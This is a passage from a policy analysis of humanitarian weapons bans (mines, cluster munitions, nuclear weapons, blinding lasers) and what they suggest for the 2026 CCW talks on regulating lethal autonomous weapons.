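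Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025. All 946 were in Myanmar and Ukraine, which are both outside the convention. Submunitions that had failed to explode when they landed caused the other 117. Membership cannot fully explain why no attack casualties were recorded on members' territory that year, since a treaty does not stop a neighbour from attacking and the year's largest war happened to be in Ukraine.

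### Companies and investors

Beenes worked on this third effect. *Don't Bank on the Bomb* and *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* use much the same method. Researchers identify the companies that make the weapon or its key components, then search financial records for the banks, insurers and pension funds that lend to those companies, help them issue bonds or own their shares. They publish the names and amounts, along with a list of institutions that refuse to invest. Campaigners use the lists to press the investors to adopt the policies of the institutions that refuse.

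A treaty gives a bank or fund a reason to exclude one kind of arms maker without judging the whole industry, and it can lead governments to forbid the investment. The Netherlands has banned direct investment in makers of cluster munitions since 2013. A Dutch fund that excludes such a company today may just be obeying the law, so an exclusion is better evidence of stigma where no law requires it.

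A decision by ABP, the pension fund for Dutch government and education staff, fits that description. In January 2018, six months after states adopted the TPNW, ABP announced that it would stop investing in producers of nuclear weapons. Dutch law did not require this, so a large investor moved towards the treaty's norm while its government stayed out of the treaty.

It is less certain how much the treaty contributed to this. PAX and its partners had been naming Dutch investors for years before the treaty existed. ABP also dropped tobacco companies in the same announcement, though no treaty had banned tobacco. This suggests that ABP was reviewing harmful products in general, and that the treaty may have strengthened a case campaigners were already making.

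When a fund sells its shares in a nuclear weapons producer, somebody else buys them, and the company loses no money directly. Exclusion starts to put pressure on a company when so many lenders refuse that it has to pay more for credit, or when nuclear work is a small enough part of its business that it would rather give up the work than the investors. Governments are the only customers for nuclear weapons, and a government that wants them can pay whatever the work costs. Where the state owns the factories, as in North Korea, there are no outside shareholders to persuade.

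PAX has more recently found that the number of investors in nuclear weapons producers is rising. ABP's exit shows that campaigners can change an institution's policy, but the rising total suggests that new investors have more than replaced those that left. This weakens the claim that the TPNW is cutting the industry off from finance. Rising military budgets are a likely reason for the increase, since they make weapons makers more profitable. The number might have risen faster without the campaign, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

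For cluster munitions, the best evidence would be a company that stopped production because of its investors while customers still wanted to buy. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production. In September 2025, it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Whatever had ended production in Israel did not prevent it from accepting a large order. Of the four countries on Beenes and Uiterwaal's 2018 list of producers, all but Brazil were still making cluster munitions in 2025 and 2026.

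### The countries that left

The most serious evidence against the premise is that some members have left the earlier weapons treaties. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which no state had left before, and by the end of February 2026 all five were out. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation for the duration of the war. The treaty doesn't allow suspension. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

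All five governments cited security. Their countries are on or near the border of Russia, which invaded a neighbour in 2022 and has laid mines there on a huge scale. Russia never accepted the ban, so in a war with Russia the treaty would bind only the defender. Mines are also cheap and slow an advancing army, which matters most to a small country that would have to hold out until its allies arrived. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said they would still respect the laws of war, including the protection of civilians.

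According to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), Poland wants to be able to mine its eastern border and intends to produce millions of antipersonnel mines together with Finland.

Campaigners reply, first, that the treaty is still gaining members. Lebanon joined in May 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) contrasts this with the five withdrawals. Lebanon had said for years that its security situation prevented it from joining, but it joined at a dangerous time. The example gives the campaigners some support, but Lebanon has suffered from mines far more than it has relied on them. It says it has never produced or exported any, and mines and other remnants of war killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected to need mines against an invasion.

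They also warn that one exit leads to another. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, said that Lithuania's departure had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and that states should beware of "a wider domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). The order of events is consistent with this, but Lithuania's neighbours faced the same threat from Russia and might have left anyway. Every country to leave either treaty so far has been close to Russia, which suggests that this threat influenced them more than Lithuania's example did.

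The campaigners' best argument is that an army that mines its own border endangers its own citizens, who live and farm there or will one day return. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in the year after the Assad government fell. This is a strong reason to count the harm mines do over decades, but it is not evidence against the claim that they would help to stop an invasion. A government that fears occupation may accept the danger to its own people.

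These exits damage the third premise more than continued use by Russia or Myanmar does. Supporters of a ban never promised that all outsiders would obey it, but they did expect members to stay. Five states left because a major power outside the treaty made membership seem too risky. The effect on members, the best established of the three, therefore depends partly on what non-members do. It has not collapsed, since about 97 percent of members stayed. But those that left had the strongest military reason to want the weapon back, and the same could happen to a treaty on autonomous weapons if its members came to think they needed them.

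The withdrawals also gave the remaining members a chance to show that leaving has consequences. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), the English-speaking arm of Handicap International, wants governments to condemn any use of cluster munitions by any state, whether or not it has joined the convention. But when the five announced they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, ICBL-CMC found the public reaction of other members "relatively muted". Many of those members are NATO allies of the five and had their own reasons not to shame them.

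## Whether autonomous weapons fit the model

The fourth premise is that autonomous weapons are similar enough to the weapons that states have already banned for the method to work again. In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against antipersonnel landmines and blinding lasers. The laser case is a useful addition because states banned those weapons by consensus within the CCW in 1995, before armies relied on them.

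Rosert and Sauer judged each campaign by how it described the weapon, whom it won over and where it sought new law. On their account, a good description is simple and concrete, and links the weapon to something people already condemn. A campaign also needs the backing of well-known organisations such as the ICRC, a large group of governments, and an influential government to lead them. It should look for a forum that gives campaigners access and doesn't let one state block an agreement.

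They found that the campaign against autonomous weapons recruited supporters well but copied too much else from its predecessors. People understand that mines maim civilians and lasers can blind, but "killer robots" sounded like science fiction, which made it easy for opponents to call the talks premature. Campaigners also argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which might one day stop being true as technology improves. The campaigners were considering leaving the CCW even though only 30 of its members wanted a ban and no government had offered to lead.

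Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, an objection that holds however accurate the machine becomes. They recommended asking for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also suggested staying in the CCW and pressing for majority votes, since the convention itself does not require consensus.

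Support has grown a great deal since then. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half of the world's governments, backing such an instrument halfway through the CCW review conference of November 2026. Rosert and Sauer had put the critical mass for a new norm at about a third of states, and noted that only 25 supported a declaration on cluster munitions at the 2006 CCW conference, just before Norway started its own talks. The figures of 30 and 98 are not quite comparable, because a binding instrument could contain few outright prohibitions, but a shortage of supporters is no longer the main problem.

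### A function rather than an object

Autonomy is harder for a treaty to describe than a landmine because it is not an object. Rosert and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one.

A treaty of prohibitions plus regulations is meant to deal with this. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and circumstances of use for all others. Suppose an army has a loitering munition with software that recognises targets. Under rules like the ICRC's, the answer would depend on how the army used it:

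- An operator watches the video feed and approves each attack. The munition is not working as an autonomous weapon, so the new rules do not apply.
- A commander sends it out for twenty minutes over an area without civilians, to attack only air defence radars. It selects and attacks them by itself, but the treaty would probably allow this, because the commander understands what it will do and has set tight limits.
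- A commander sends it over a town to attack anyone it classifies as a fighter. The treaty would forbid this.
- A commander sends it to hunt tanks for six hours across farmland dotted with villages. The answer depends on details that negotiators would have to settle, such as how long a search may last and how sure the commander must be that no civilians are nearby.

Most of these cases are manageable, so the objection still allows for a treaty, but one without much of what made the landmine treaty effective. Because the same munition serves all four uses, members would have no stockpile to destroy. Governments would instead promise to use a weapon only in certain ways, and outsiders could seldom check whether they complied. A ban on possession would make sense only for a narrower group of weapons, such as munitions built solely to hunt people.

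Negotiators have also made some progress on the definition. In September 2026 a CCW expert group that included Russia and the United States agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Civilian software and unseen victims

Another objection is that the technology has too many peaceful uses to ban. Software that finds a tank in a video image is similar to software that finds a pedestrian for a self-driving car. But states have banned weapons without banning the underlying technology. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide munitions, and the 1995 protocol forbids only laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 likewise restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose, since many have industrial uses. These precedents show that a ban can be worded to allow peaceful uses, but they help less with enforcement, because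 inspectors can visit a chemical plant, while an army can change a drone's capabilities with a software update.

The landmine campaign also had photographs of amputees and hospital records from several countries, while the campaign against autonomous weapons has had little such evidence. The blinding laser ban is again encouraging, because campaigners won it with almost no victims to show. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded governments that blinding soldiers was an unacceptable way to fight. However, it could rely on a fear of blindness that everyone shares, whereas autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, and investigators may never learn which was used.

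Public opinion seems favourable even without such evidence. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites a poll in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the poll, and people who tell a pollster they support one may not care much how their government votes in Geneva.

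### Military value and the war in Ukraine

Landmine campaigners could argue that mines did little to decide wars, but that argument is harder to make about autonomous weapons, which need fewer operators, react faster than a person can, and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Supporters also say the weapons may be more precise.

Campaigners have two replies. One is that a treaty that mostly regulates autonomous weapons would leave armies many of these advantages, including defensive guns and munitions that hunt radars. The other is that the advantages shrink once both sides have the weapons, while the danger remains that a war will escalate faster than anyone can stop it. The second reply gives rivals a good reason for restraint, but it works only if they accept the treaty. The nuclear ban has a similar problem, and the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty showed that governments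 may reconsider a ban when they feel threatened. Military value weakens the fourth premise more than any other difference from the earlier cases.

The war in Ukraine shows that value, and it bears on Mines Action Canada's claim that a ban is much easier before anyone has used the weapon. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, a category that includes weapons whose targets a person still approves. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but not yet on a large scale.

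It is therefore too late for a ban before first use, though perhaps not for one before widespread use. Battlefield use hurts the campaign because armies will defend weapons they are used to, have factories for, and can make a military case for. It also helps a little, because nobody can still dismiss the weapons as science fiction. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions show that use alone does not prevent a ban. But by the time those weapons were banned, campaigners had a mass of evidence about civilian harm, and the evidence from Ukraine could just as easily convince governments that they need autonomous drones. The claim that an early ban is easier still holds, but it now counts against the campaign because the easiest time has passed.

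### A government to lead

Rosert and Sauer's remaining objection was that no government had taken the role that Canada and Norway played in the earlier bans. By 2026 there were at least candidates for that role. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. All but Belgium and Panama had helped to lead the cluster munitions or nuclear talks. But the seven wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, and no government is known to have announced separate talks when the November conference ended.

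### The talks of 2026

The CCW's expert group had been working since 2017. According to the United Nations (2025), the group's most recent mandate, from 2023, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument. It met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The peace organisation WILPF reports that during the March 2026 session the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft rose from over 40 to over 70, after a group of African states joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them.

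The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require human control and judgement, and people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility. In den Bosch called this a monumental result and evidence that the CCW still worked, but Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

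Russia opposed new rules at the same meeting, arguing that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide its form. The first argument has some force, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But they do not expressly require human control, and if each government defines control for itself, it can approve whatever it is already doing.

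On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The quoted phrase does not include the word "binding", so the vote does not show that 163 governments want a treaty. At least 65 of the 163 were missing from the campaign's list of 98 three weeks later.

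The review conference opened on 16 November with a draft mandate from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee. The draft provided for fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028 to produce a protocol. Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the European Union and other observers speaking. Russia did block the agenda on the first day.

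Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the rest of the week. A clear majority supported the draft at first. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three states had removed both. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would have legal force.

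Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and some of this happened in private. But the Reuters report in the Straits Times also describes Russia repeatedly raising objections and proposing small amendments. The United States explained its position less, but that position is clear. A State Department spokesman declined to comment on the draft mandate, and Løvold reports that Washington, like Moscow, had earlier favoured open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. ABC News says both countries want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Israel also opposes binding rules.

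The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate. The expert group previously had to list possible elements of an instrument and now has to write one, so the talks did move forward, though much less than most participants wanted.

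The week is good evidence for the first premise, that a consensus forum lets a few states block a ban. But they can block it only while they stay opposed. The blinding laser protocol passed under the same consensus practice because the United States, which had opposed a ban, became one of its main supporters and adopted its own policy against using the weapons. Neither Russia nor the United States showed any sign of changing its mind about autonomous weapons in 2026.

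### The routes now open

| Route | Whom it would bind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **CCW until 2028** | States that accept a new protocol, possibly including major powers; nobody, if the text is non-binding | No objection from any of the 128 members |
| **General Assembly conference** | States that ratify the treaty | Sponsors and a majority vote in the Assembly |
| **Stand-alone process** | States that ratify the treaty | A government to host and lead it, and enough others willing to come |

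The best reason to stay in the CCW is that a treaty without the main military powers would be worth less for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever its neighbours do. Giving up autonomous weapons gives it little protection from them, because the drones that threaten its people belong to someone else, so it needs its rivals to accept limits too. Britain told the September meeting that the CCW was uniquely suited to the subject, and China also wants to develop rules there. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of the seven, urged delegates in November not to leave empty-handed.

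Blanchard has criticised "ban or bust" thinking, which treats anything short of a ban as failure. The September elements give that criticism some support. An agreed requirement of human control, even without legal force, could prevent some of the harm a treaty is meant to prevent if armies followed it. But Russia and the United States have kept the power to decide how much the final text requires. Russia also calls the CCW the best possible forum and says that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, a position that serves its interests because it has a veto there. Including major powers is valuable only if they are willing to accept something, and after more than twelve years of discussion they have accepted no binding rule.

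A General Assembly conference would let Russia and the United States take part without giving them a veto. Since abstentions do not count, the 98 supporters of a binding instrument could probably win a vote. The 163 votes for October's resolution suggest that others might join them, although some governments may have supported it because it asked for negotiations in the CCW. Russia and the United States could still stay away, as the nuclear-armed states did in 2017.

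A stand-alone process could begin with fewer states, as the landmine and cluster munitions talks did. The organisers could require states to commit to prohibitions before joining, which would protect the text from the treatment it received in November. But this condition would keep out undecided governments with advanced armed forces, whose participation would matter most. The strong landmine treaty led to the clearance of a great deal of land despite its limited membership, but a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would change much less if only states without them signed it.

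Governments can pursue more than one route at once. CCW members tightened their rules on landmines in 1996, the same year that Canada invited states to negotiate a ban. The new mandate doesn't prevent a similar move now, but it makes one less likely. In 2006 the CCW refused even to negotiate on cluster munitions, so Norway could say that the forum had failed. In 2026 it agreed to keep drafting, and a cautious government can reasonably choose to wait for the result. Løvold's conclusion that serious states must now go elsewhere will persuade few of them unless a government with some standing goes first. The governments most likely to do so are the seven that made the October proposal and Norway, which called that month for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations.
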